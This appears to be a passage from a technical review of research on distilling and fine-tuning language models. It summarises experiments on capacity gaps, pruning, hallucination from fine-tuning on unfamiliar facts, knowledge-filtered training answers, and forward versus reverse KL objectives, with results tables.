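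### Open questions and copied answers

In pretraining, a teacher's advantage could come simply from training on more data than the student. *Distilled Pretraining* (Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja, 2025) removed that advantage by training an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 1-billion-parameter students on the same 1 trillion tokens. Distillation still generally improved scores on standard benchmarks, including Natural Questions. This supports He and colleagues' finding that distillation can help recall in pretraining, and shows that the benefit does not depend on the teacher's having extra data.

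On tests that require the student to use supplied text, however, distilled students were ahead with less training, but their advantage shrank as the amount of data grew. At 1 trillion tokens, they did worse than ordinary students at finding a detail in a long document and at answering questions whose supplied passage contradicts well-known facts, where the right response is to follow the passage. Distillation could thus make a student more accurate when answering from memory but less faithful to a supplied document.

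Goyal and colleagues explain both results with a model that predicts each token from the one before. Many words can follow "I work at", but each example in real text shows only one of them, while a perfect teacher gives the whole distribution at once. If up to p different tokens can follow, learning the probabilities to within an error of ε takes roughly p/ε² times as many examples without the teacher. When only one token can follow, as when copying a name from earlier in the text, a single example is enough, so a perfect teacher doesn't help and an imperfect one adds noise.

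Goyal and colleagues therefore suggest turning distillation off for the 15% of tokens where the teacher has the lowest entropy, which improved two of the three types of test with supplied text. Switch Distillation does the reverse and distils only on low-entropy tokens. When He and colleagues tried Goyal and colleagues' rule in mid-training with the 7B teacher, the resulting model scored 32.2 on reasoning and 28.6 on recall, both lower than with plain forward KL.

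The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because high entropy can reflect either many valid answers or missing knowledge. Soft labels are informative when many answers are valid, but when knowledge is missing they take probability away from the one right answer. Early in pretraining, a student has plenty to learn from open-ended continuations. By mid-training, obscure facts matter more for recall, and a developer cannot tell from entropy alone which case applies.

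Faithfulness does not always fall, either. In experiments by He and colleagues, student models scored 41.9% on DROP, which asks questions about a supplied passage, after mid-training with forward KL, and 29.8% after mid-training with next-token prediction. The teachers were instruction-tuned, and DROP also requires arithmetic, so the gain may reflect better reasoning more than closer reading.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

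A stronger teacher has more facts to pass on, but a small student may be less able to imitate it. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The 2023 paper *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* proposed that a developer could calculate the best teacher size from the student's size.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested the idea with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss. If L is the teacher's loss on real text, and the student has N parameters and trains on D tokens, their formula has the form

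student's loss = L + m(L) · (A / N^a + B / D^b)^c

where A, B, a, b and c are constants that they estimated from the experiments. The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. The multiplier m(L), which also depends on how well the student would do without a teacher, grows as L falls, because a better teacher is harder to copy. Improving the teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. Past some point, the second effect wins and the student gets worse.

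Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training matches or beats distillation once the student has enough data or computing power. Below a threshold that depends on student size, distillation is more efficient if the teacher already exists or has other uses. Their scaling law predicts average loss over all tokens, and only a small share of those tokens state facts. It therefore may not explain He and colleagues' mid-training result, even though the student in that experiment had already trained on 4 trillion tokens.

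Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, paired a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 24 teachers of different sizes and amounts of training. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student raised the student's benchmark accuracy by 4.3% relative to ordinary training, compared with 3.5% for a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher and 2.8% for an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The largest teacher helped more when it had trained on only 30 billion tokens, raising accuracy by 4.3%. A teacher's loss predicted how well the student fitted text like its training data, as the scaling law implies, but predicted benchmark accuracy poorly.

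Their 15 benchmarks cover knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, but none requires a model to answer an open question with a fact. Results from He and colleagues suggest that the pattern may not carry over to such questions. In mid-training, distilling from their 7B teacher generally gave better reasoning and multiple-choice scores than distilling from the 13B teacher, which is consistent with a capacity gap. But recall under forward KL was 29.0 with either teacher. After post-training, it was 28.4 with the 13B teacher and 27.4 with the 7B, so the larger teacher was, if anything, better for facts.

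### Distilling a pruned model

Instead of starting a student from random weights, developers can prune a large model, removing the layers or connections that seem least important, and then distil to recover the lost performance. *Ministral 3*, a 2026 report on Mistral's small models, describes Cascade Distillation, which prunes Mistral Small 3.1, trains the result on a teacher's logits, and repeats both steps to produce successively smaller models. In experiments on Nvidia's Minitron models, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) found that a pruned model was a much better starting point than random weights, and that distillation recovered its performance better than ordinary training did.

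Yuan and colleagues provide a matched comparison that includes factual recall. They pruned DeepSeek V3 from 671 billion parameters to 24 billion in three steps, distilling after each one. They then trained two copies of the pruned model on the same 100 billion tokens, one with ordinary next-token prediction and the other with only soft labels from DeepSeek V3.1 Base.

| | Before | Next-token prediction | Distillation |
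|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 54.2 | 54.7 | **55.5** |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.0 | **44.0** | 39.7 |
| MATH | 40.2 | **43.4** | 40.6 |

Here distillation was slightly better for recall and clearly worse for hard reasoning, the reverse of what He and colleagues found in mid-training. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the distilled copy solved none of the problems in 128 attempts at each, while the other copy solved 23%.

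The choice of teacher probably explains much of the difference in reasoning. DeepSeek V3.1 Base had not gone through post-training, whereas He and colleagues' Instruct teachers had. Goyal and colleagues compared base, instruction-tuned and reinforcement-learning versions of one teacher, and the reinforcement-learning version produced the student that did best in mathematics, code and general benchmarks.

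The difference in recall is harder to explain. Only a third of Yuan and colleagues' training text was general, and the rest was mathematics and code. Ordinary training on it raised TriviaQA scores by less than half a point. When the text contains few new facts, a teacher's probabilities may be a better source of them, and Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments show that soft labels can carry facts that the training examples omit. Yuan and colleagues' student was also much larger than OLMo 2 1B and had already learned from teachers on 1.4 trillion tokens across the three rounds of pruning. But distillation's advantage was only 0.8 points on a single test, which is weak evidence that it helps recall at this stage.

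Yuan and colleagues also found that using next-token prediction for mathematics and code, and distillation for everything else, did better overall than using either loss alone. In a test by He and colleagues, nearly the opposite rule, distilling only on mathematics and instruction data, scored 7.2 points below Switch Distillation on reasoning and 1.3 below on recall. When Yuan and colleagues used teacher entropy to choose the loss for each token, the results did not consistently match the better of the two single losses. The teacher's probability for the true token was a more reliable signal, because entropy can also be low when the teacher is confidently wrong.

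## Experiments on fine-tuning with teacher-written answers

A student model learns most of the facts it will ever know before supervised fine-tuning. Gao and Schulman argued that fine-tuning it on answers that go beyond those facts teaches it to make things up when it cannot answer a question. Many of the experiments instead measure whether the student starts to fail questions it could answer before, and most use training answers that did not come from a teacher.

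### Copying ChatGPT's style

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results close to ChatGPT's own. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

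The students had learned ChatGPT's style. GPT-4 judged 98% of their answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 57% for the base model. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student did too 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, a student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

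Accuracy on Natural Questions shows how little the style had to do with knowledge. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training text | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17% | 20% |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers by ChatGPT | **22%** | **27%** |

The drop in the second row may reflect the format of the students' answers rather than lost knowledge. The scoring requires an exact match with a short reference answer, and a student trained to chat may give the correct answer within a longer paragraph. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between conversational training and the benchmark's format. They did not count abstentions, so we can't tell from the scores how often the students invented an answer.

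The last row seems to conflict with the claim that training on unfamiliar facts does harm. ChatGPT had more factual knowledge than LLaMA, so some of its 6,000 answers probably contained facts the student had not learned, yet accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points. Such a small set is unlikely to have covered the test questions, so it probably taught the student to reply briefly with facts it had already learned. The students were also trained on each example only once, and later experiments suggest that unfamiliar facts do little damage that early in training.

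### Known and unknown facts

Testing the claim directly requires knowing which training facts are new to the student. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, identified these facts for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, using questions built from Wikidata. They asked the base model each question with ten different sets of solved examples. For each set, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question. They sorted the questions into four categories.

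| Category | When the base model is right | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most likely answer, with every set of examples | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Most likely answer, with some sets | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only in some random samples | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | Never | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

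Each fine-tuning run used 6,142 questions, with a different share of Unknown facts. The test questions had no subjects or answers in common with the training set, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. The model had not learned to abstain, so lower accuracy meant more wrong answers.

The damage depended on how long training lasted. The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After 5 to 10 passes over the data, when accuracy peaked, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and the Unknown examples were clearly harmful. If K and U are the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model has learned, out of N in total, its test accuracy in per cent was roughly

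accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K/N − 8.3 · U/N

When half the examples are Unknown, the formula predicts that learning them lowers accuracy by about 4 points. Observed accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Much of the loss was on questions the model could answer reliably before fine-tuning. After 50 passes on Unknown facts alone, it answered only 55.8% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, compared with 98.4% after the same training on HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy also fell on other types of question, though by less. For example, fine-tuning on the locations of unfamiliar places made the model less accurate on questions about who founded a company.

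Stopping early or removing Unknown examples avoids most of this. Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the highest accuracy, 43.6% compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown examples, the facts the model knew best, because it improved the model's answers to other questions it only half knew. A filter that keeps only what a student reliably knows could therefore reduce the student's recall.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". This comes closest to Gao and Schulman's argument because it gives the student a way to decline. The results below are Gekhman's accuracy figures multiplied by the share of questions answered, after 50 passes through training data in which half the questions were Unknown.

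| Training target for Unknown questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | **38.8%** | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 34.4% | **21.2%** | 44.4% |

With the new targets, the model gave about 4 fewer correct answers and 40 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Kang and colleagues, cited by Gekhman and colleagues, found that a fine-tuned model tends to answer unfamiliar questions with the kind of response its training data paired with unfamiliar questions, which may explain why the new targets work.

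### Interference between similar names

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied why a model loses facts it knew. They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, training each on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know. In the smallest model, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% within two passes over the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they left the new facts out, accuracy stayed near 96%.

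They considered three possible causes: the model might have learned to answer regardless of whether it has the relevant information, it might have run out of capacity, or the new facts might have interfered with similar old ones. To tell these apart, they taught the model the countries of invented places. One set of places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Another had random codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee, and two more sets mixed the two styles. Training was otherwise identical. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the cosine between the base model's internal representations of the invented names and of real cities.

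| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two tokens replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one token replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | **10.3 points** |

With a million new facts, the loss grew to 39 points for name-like places but never exceeded 4 points for codes. A shortage of capacity should have hurt in both cases, so interference is the better explanation.

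Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that links each subject's internal representation, its key k, to an output vector u for the answer. One training step on a new fact, with key k_new and answer a, changes the score of any answer y for an old subject by

change = η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are dot products. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also moves its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the names have similar keys. Training on a random code makes an equally large update but affects Milan little, because their keys barely overlap. The chance of forgetting an old fact rises with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with it, and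 falls with the margin by which the right answer led. The theory predicts which facts are at greater risk, but not exact rates. Facts that the smallest model had only partly known fared worse, falling from 64% to 43%, which is consistent with the predicted effect of the margin.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, a 2025 paper, complicates this picture slightly.

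 The paper cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, so some interference may not depend on similar names.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage in two ways. The simpler one was to update only the attention layers and freeze the rest. The smallest model then learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. The other was self-distillation, in which the teacher is an earlier copy of the student. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and continued training on all the facts with the loss

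cross-entropy + forward KL from the frozen copy

With self-distillation, the model's accuracy on new facts was within 1.5 points of standard SFT, and its accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points. Penalties on how far the weights moved worked much less well. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, self-distillation kept accuracy on old facts at about 95%, compared with 85% to 86% under standard SFT. The soft labels in self-distillation reflect what the student itself knows, so they avoid the mismatch that a larger teacher creates.

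In one test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on teacher-written answers, using 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset that an OpenAI model wrote. Accuracy on held-out facts was 82.0% before training, 79.5% after standard SFT, and 85.2% after training with self-distillation. Ordinary teacher-written data thus caused a far smaller net loss of accuracy than a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model.

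In these experiments, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right, and the main tests use only facts it knew well. They therefore don't measure what the model does when it doesn't know the answer. A student could retain every old fact and still make up birthdays for people it knows nothing about, so interference is a second cause of hallucination and doesn't refute Gao's and Schulman's argument.

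### Keeping answers within the student's knowledge

If unknown facts in the training answers cause the trouble, a developer can take them out. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared several ways of doing so on 3,468 prompts from OASST1, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, tests every claim in an answer against the base model:

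1. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini splits the answer into claims, 18.5 on average, and marks the 62% that depend on knowledge.
2. For each of those, it writes five questions that the claim would answer.
3. The base model answers each question twice without seeing the claim.
4. gpt-5-mini labels each reply as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The claim counts as known if at least two questions drew a supporting reply and no more than two drew a contradicting one.
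5. gpt-5-mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

One original answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen3-4B-Base gave 27% all ten times, so the rewritten answer leaves the figure out. Overall, the method classified 79% of the knowledge-dependent claims as known and turned 302 answers into refusals. The gpt-5-mini calls cost $44. At the same price per prompt, the calls for a fine-tuning set as large as OLMo 2 1B's would cost about $11,000.

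The other methods differ in how they decide what the student knows. UNIT, from *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025), uses the probability the base model assigns to a claim in context. Becker and colleagues tested the variant that deletes low-probability claims. Another variant keeps those claims and trains the model to state its uncertainty after answering. This variant did not significantly change how truthful the answers were.

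*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) replaces human answers to factual prompts with answers the base model writes itself, then adds a preference stage. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Lin's team found that training a model on answers that drew on retrieved documents made it less factual than training it on answers it wrote unaided. This is surprising, since the retrieved text should have made the training answers more accurate. Becker and colleagues' Evidence Rewrite also starts from the base model's own answers, but deletes the claims that Wikipedia does not support.

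Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on each version and asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people. They also tested the models on WildHalu, which asks about 500 varied subjects, roughly half of which have no Wikipedia page. The share of supported claims excludes refusals and claims that the evidence neither confirmed nor refuted.

| Training answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share supported | Share supported, WildHalu |
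|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (standard SFT) | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
| FLAME, fine-tuning half | 6 | **5,066** | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| UNIT, deletion | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | **56.2%** | **84.2%** |

FLAME's self-written answers did not help. A base model also makes things up, and training on its errors may reinforce them. UNIT seems to offer the best tradeoff, because it raised the share of supported claims on biographies by 9 points without reducing their number or increasing refusals. Recall Rewrite changed the share most, but the model trained with it refused half the biographies and stated half as many supported facts. The pattern was similar but milder with OLMo 3 7B, where the share rose from 37.3% to 47.3% and refusals rose from 3 to 120.

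### Changing only the share of known claims

The comparison of methods changes several things at once, including the number of refusals in the training data, so Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They used three training sets, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals to the same prompts, and varied only how many of the knowledge-dependent claims in the answers the base model knew.

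| Known claims in training answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share supported | Share supported, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | **51.8%** | **84.7%** |
| 50% | 13 | **4,268** | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

All three students were trained on 302 examples of declining to answer, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge went on to decline often, probably because its refusals coincided with gaps in what it knew. When the answers also contained facts a student didn't know, nothing in the data linked ignorance to refusing. This result is the most direct support so far for the claim that training a student on answers beyond its knowledge teaches it to make things up.

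However, going from half known to none known changed almost nothing, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a steady decline as the model learned more Unknown facts. The answers also got shorter, from 16.5 claims to 12.6, as the known share fell. The test covers one model and one dataset.

### Better knowledge or more caution

Recall Rewrite only removes facts from the training data, so any gain has to come from using existing knowledge better or from answering less. Becker and colleagues' per-person comparison can separate the two. Their averages and totals imply that the standard SFT model wrote about roughly 496 of the 500 people, and that the Recall Rewrite model wrote about roughly 248 of those and declined the other 248.

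| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT, on the 248 people Recall Rewrite declined | 1,400 | 5,100 |
| Standard SFT, on the 248 people both wrote about | 3,600 | 3,900 |
| Recall Rewrite, on the 248 people both wrote about | 2,600 | 2,000 |

Refusals account for nearly three-quarters of the drop in false claims. Among the people both models wrote about, the share of claims that were supported rose from 49% to 56%. About 8 of the 20 points gained on biographies therefore came from more accurate answers, and the rest came from declining to write about the hardest people. The more accurate biographies also had fewer true claims, 10.3 each compared with 14.7.

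Most of Recall Rewrite's refusals were sensible. For 224 of the 248 people that only standard SFT wrote about, fewer than 40% of standard SFT's claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. Recall Rewrite also showed signs of better recall. Asked about Monocle3, it correctly described software for analysing gene activity in single cells, while standard SFT described a brain implant. But when Recall Rewrite did guess, the details it made up were no better than standard SFT's. For example, it said that the Pokémon Glaceon has wings.

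A test with made-up subjects shows how blunt the caution can be. On questions in which nouns had been swapped for invented ones,

 the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose from 51% under standard SFT to 79% under Recall Rewrite. However, the precision figures imply that the share of answerable questions it declined also rose, from about 24% to 47%. Counting both kinds, it made the right choice 65.9% of the time, up from 63.3%. On questions with false premises, the figure fell slightly.

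The number of refusals in the training data matters a great deal. In a separate run, Becker and colleagues kept only 100 of them and left the method otherwise unchanged. The student refused 66 biographies. Its share of supported claims was 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's 45.1%, and it made far fewer supported claims than UNIT. Some of the training refusals were mistakes, such as declining to tell a joke. The student learned from those too, and refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing.

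A model can raise its FActScore by refusing more often, because this evaluation counts a refusal as fully supported. Recall Rewrite's score on biographies rose from 34.1% to 76.4%. A developer who wants a student that rarely misleads may still prefer Recall Rewrite, but UNIT suits one who wants a student that keeps answering.

### Answers that a teacher wrote

People wrote the OASST1 answers without imitating a larger model, although gpt-5-mini later edited them. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) come closer to distillation in *PRISM*, where they fine-tuned students on real users' prompts with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The studies also differ in what their tests measured.

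| Study | Source of the training answers | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues | ChatGPT | Correct answers |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Wikidata | Correct answers; abstentions in one test |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Wikidata and invented facts; an OpenAI model in the Alpaca test | Known facts lost |
| Becker and colleagues | Volunteers, edited by gpt-5-mini | True and false claims, refusals |
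| Xu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | Correct answers with passages supplied |

The best evidence that fine-tuning on facts the student doesn't know increases hallucination therefore comes from text that no teacher wrote. The same mechanism should apply to teacher-written answers, since it depends on whether the student knows a fact and not on who wrote it. The effect may differ in size, because a teacher chooses which facts to mention and how confidently to state them.

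PRISM keeps the teacher's answers but makes the student less confident about doubtful ones. Each sentence gets a risk score r between 0 and 1 for how poorly its facts are supported, and it inherits a higher score from any earlier sentence it depends on. If p is the student's probability for the teacher's token, the method adds a penalty at tokens that state facts, in proportion to

r · [−log(1 − p)]

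The penalty grows as the student becomes more certain. It applies only if the teacher's token is already the student's first choice and would remain so if its probability p were multiplied by 1 − r, where r is the risk score. At the maximum risk of 1, the reduced probability is zero and the token can't remain the first choice, so the most doubtful claims receive no penalty. Because the score reflects how well a claim is supported, a true fact that the student has never learned can also receive little or no penalty.

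Xu and colleagues compared PRISM with two methods that account for the student's knowledge. SEAL adds a special token that lets the student reject targets that don't fit that knowledge. NOVA keeps only training examples that resemble the student's own sampled answers. The table gives accuracy on PopQA.

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 58.5% | 54.9% | 58.2% |
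| SEAL | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.8% |
| NOVA | 58.9% | 59.1% | 50.9% |
| PRISM | **59.5%** | **60.8%** | **59.8%** |

PRISM's clearest gain is on Qwen3 8B, but the baseline there looks unusually weak. After standard SFT, the 8B model scored below the 4B model on PopQA and far below it on instruction-following, so part of the gain may only make up for a poor baseline run. NOVA, the closest of the three to Becker and colleagues' approach, helped Qwen3 8B but lowered Llama's score by 7 points. In every case the student was given five retrieved passages, so these scores mostly reflect how well it used them and are weak evidence of what it would invent from memory.

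## Experiments on the distillation objective after pretraining

On-policy distillation usually combines student-written text with reverse KL. Comparing it with ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's answers therefore changes both which model writes the training text and how the loss measures the mismatch between student and teacher.

### Facts and skills as separate tests

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) uses invented arithmetic to separate learning new skills from learning new knowledge. A fact is a table that assigns a random digit to each of the 100 possible pairs of digits. To combine two four-digit numbers, the model looks up one pair of digits at a time, so 1234 and 5678 might give 9025. No rule connects the entries, so the model has to memorise them.

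A skill is the ability to carry out seven of these operations in the right order. In a chain, each step uses the previous step's result. In a branching tree, the model computes separate branches and has to retrieve an earlier result when it combines them.

Tang and Yang made 25 tables and taught each starting student 20 of them, using single operations and chains. They then trained three copies of each student to serve as teachers, one on the five missing tables, one on trees, and one on both. Since each teacher was the same size as its student, a lack of capacity cannot explain a failure to learn. They distilled each teacher into a fresh copy of the starting student, using student-written text and reverse KL. The results below are averages for Qwen3 0.6B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 3 7B.

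| What the teacher had learned | Test of the student | One answer correct | At least one of 32 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five missing tables | Single operations | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Five missing tables | Seven-step chains | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Branching trees | Trees with unseen structures | **79.1%** | **88.1%** |

When the teacher was an unchanged copy of the student, the scores were 0.03% on single operations and 0.7% on unseen trees. The student therefore learned a general procedure for trees but could not use the new tables reliably.

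The 13.1% understates how much of the tables the students learned. An answer counts only if all four digits are right, so a student that knows a share p of the entries scores about p⁴. Qwen3 4B scored 11%, which corresponds to knowing about 58% of the entries, whereas blind guessing would get 10% of individual digits right. In one error that Tang and Yang print, a student answered 0135 instead of 8135, with three of the four digits correct.

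The errors also look like small-scale hallucinations, because the student kept to the step-by-step format but filled in wrong numbers. Its teacher never declined to answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the student would have abstained if it had seen examples of abstention.

### Why the KL direction matters for facts

Tang and Yang then varied the two choices separately on two of the models. Accuracy on the missing tables was as follows.

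| Who wrote the text | KL direction | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Reverse | 11% | 33% |
| Student | Forward | **54%** | **94%** |
| Teacher | Forward | **54%** | 93% |

Under forward KL, factual learning was almost the same whether or not the student wrote the text. Student-written text mainly helped with the trees, where it made the correct working more probable under both forward and reverse KL. With forward KL on student-written text, Qwen3 4B scored 76.4% on unseen trees, compared with 76.8% for reverse KL.

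The gradients explain the difference. Under forward KL, the upward push on the right token is T − S, as in mid-training. If R is the total reverse KL at that position, the push under reverse KL is

S · [log(T/S) + R]

The student's probability S multiplies the rest of the expression, so a token that the student gives very low probability gets almost no push, however high the teacher's probability for it is. In the invented cases below, both models divide their remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions.

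| Right answer | Teacher T | Student S | Forward push | Reverse push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten digits | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| An unfamiliar surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.95 | **0.01** |

A student that has not learned a lookup table still gives the right digit a probability of about 0.1, so it can learn something from reverse KL. The initial probability of an unfamiliar surname is much lower. Results on lookup tables may therefore understate how badly reverse KL transfers real facts.

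Tang and Yang also tried three losses that combine the two directions, all on Qwen3 4B with student-written text.

| Loss | Missing tables | Unseen trees |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average | 9.1% | 70.6% |
| EOPD, which adds forward KL where the teacher is unsure | 13.7% | 78.7% |
| ToDi, which weights the two directions separately for each vocabulary token | **64.3%** | **86.4%** |

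The formulas suggest why the first two failed on facts. The push under the Jensen–Shannon divergence also shrinks towards zero as S does. EOPD adds forward KL where the teacher is uncertain, so it misses the facts that the teacher has memorised and is sure of.

Tang and Yang used only one random seed and trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. They also distilled at a much lower learning rate than they used to train the teachers. Training longer or at a higher rate might have transferred more facts, but forward KL did far better under the same conditions.

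### Real questions and a contrary result

To test real facts, Tang and Yang collected 809 questions about things that became public in 2026, after the training data of Qwen3-4B-Base ended. They fine-tuned a teacher on the answers until it scored 84.55%, then used on-policy distillation with reverse KL to train a student on the same questions. The student's accuracy fell from 11.25% to 9.64%, a difference of 13 questions that is within the margin of error, so it learned essentially none of the new facts.

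A separate teacher trained on competition mathematics raised the student's score on held-out problems from 17.4% to 23.9% (35 to 48 of 201), a much smaller gain than on the invented trees. Tang and Yang did not repeat the test on real facts with forward KL, so the evidence for its advantage comes only from the lookup tables. They also counted only correct answers, so it is unclear how many of the other 90% were made up and how many were abstentions.

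*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) has been cited as evidence that on-policy distillation can teach facts. The same model serves as teacher and student, but only the teacher's prompt includes a worked answer. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The factual test used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, with questions such as which regions the Myanmar earthquake affected. The paper reports higher accuracy on the new material than with ordinary fine-tuning, and less forgetting of old abilities.

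These findings conflict less than they seem to. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method with reverse KL but mention that forward KL worked best in practice, so their success is consistent with Tang and Yang's finding that student-written text does not hinder learning facts. He and colleagues also found slightly better recall with forward KL than with reverse KL in mid-training.

The difference does not always show up in multiple-choice scores. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared forward KL on teacher-written text with reverse KL on student-written text. On MMLU-Pro, a Gemma 3 4B student scored 38.9% with forward KL and 39.2% with reverse KL, and a Qwen3 1.7B student scored 45.8% and 45.7%. Multiple-choice tests only require a student to recognise an answer, and most of the relevant facts were probably not new to it.

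The gain in skill may also be more limited outside invented tasks. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) describes on-policy distillation from Qwen3 8B into students of 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. In all 27 combinations of training route, student size and mathematics benchmark, the distilled student's accuracy in one attempt stayed below the share of problems it could solve at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before distillation. At most an eighth of the gain came from problems it had never solved before. Tang and Yang's students did learn to solve trees that they could hardly ever solve before, but their teachers were the same size as the students and the task was much narrower.

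### Learning more facts or stating fewer falsehoods

A loss that teaches a student more facts does not necessarily lead it to make fewer false statements. Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) partly test this in *Distilling What Matters*. They trained five students to follow instructions, using student-written text throughout. GPT-5 Mini then compared the responses with reference answers and scored their factuality from 0 to 100. "Skewed reverse KL" replaces the teacher's distribution with a blend of the teacher's and student's distributions, and CaRE is the paper's proposed method.

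| Teacher and student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Skewed reverse KL | CaRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B to 0.1B | 16.7 | 17.0 | 19.5 | **21.0** |
| GPT-2 1.5B to 0.8B | 15.7 | 13.3 | 16.9 | **19.1** |
| OPT 2.7B to 125M | 15.5 | 18.2 | **20.2** | 18.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B to 2B | 18.2 | 20.7 | 20.6 | **21.6** |
| OpenLLaMA 7B to 3B | 27.9 | 34.7 | **35.3** | 33.8 |

Reverse KL beat forward KL in four of the five pairs, the opposite of Tang and Yang's result. The two tests measure different things, because Tang and Yang tested students on facts absent from their training, whereas a student can answer most instructions using what it has already learned. Reverse KL penalises a student for generating text that its teacher assigns low probability, which should help with such instructions. However, a single score cannot separate missing facts from invented ones, and all of these scores are low.

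CaRE chooses the direction for each token. It defines a model's confidence as 1 minus its entropy divided by the largest possible entropy, and applies

forward KL if the teacher's confidence ≥ the student's, otherwise reverse KL

In principle this suits facts well, because a fact that only the teacher knows should get forward KL, whereas Switch Distillation applies reverse KL where the teacher is most confident. But Sengupta and colleagues didn't test recall of new facts, and their method had the best average factuality in only three of the five pairs. They present its advantage as robustness, since each fixed loss did badly in at least one setting.

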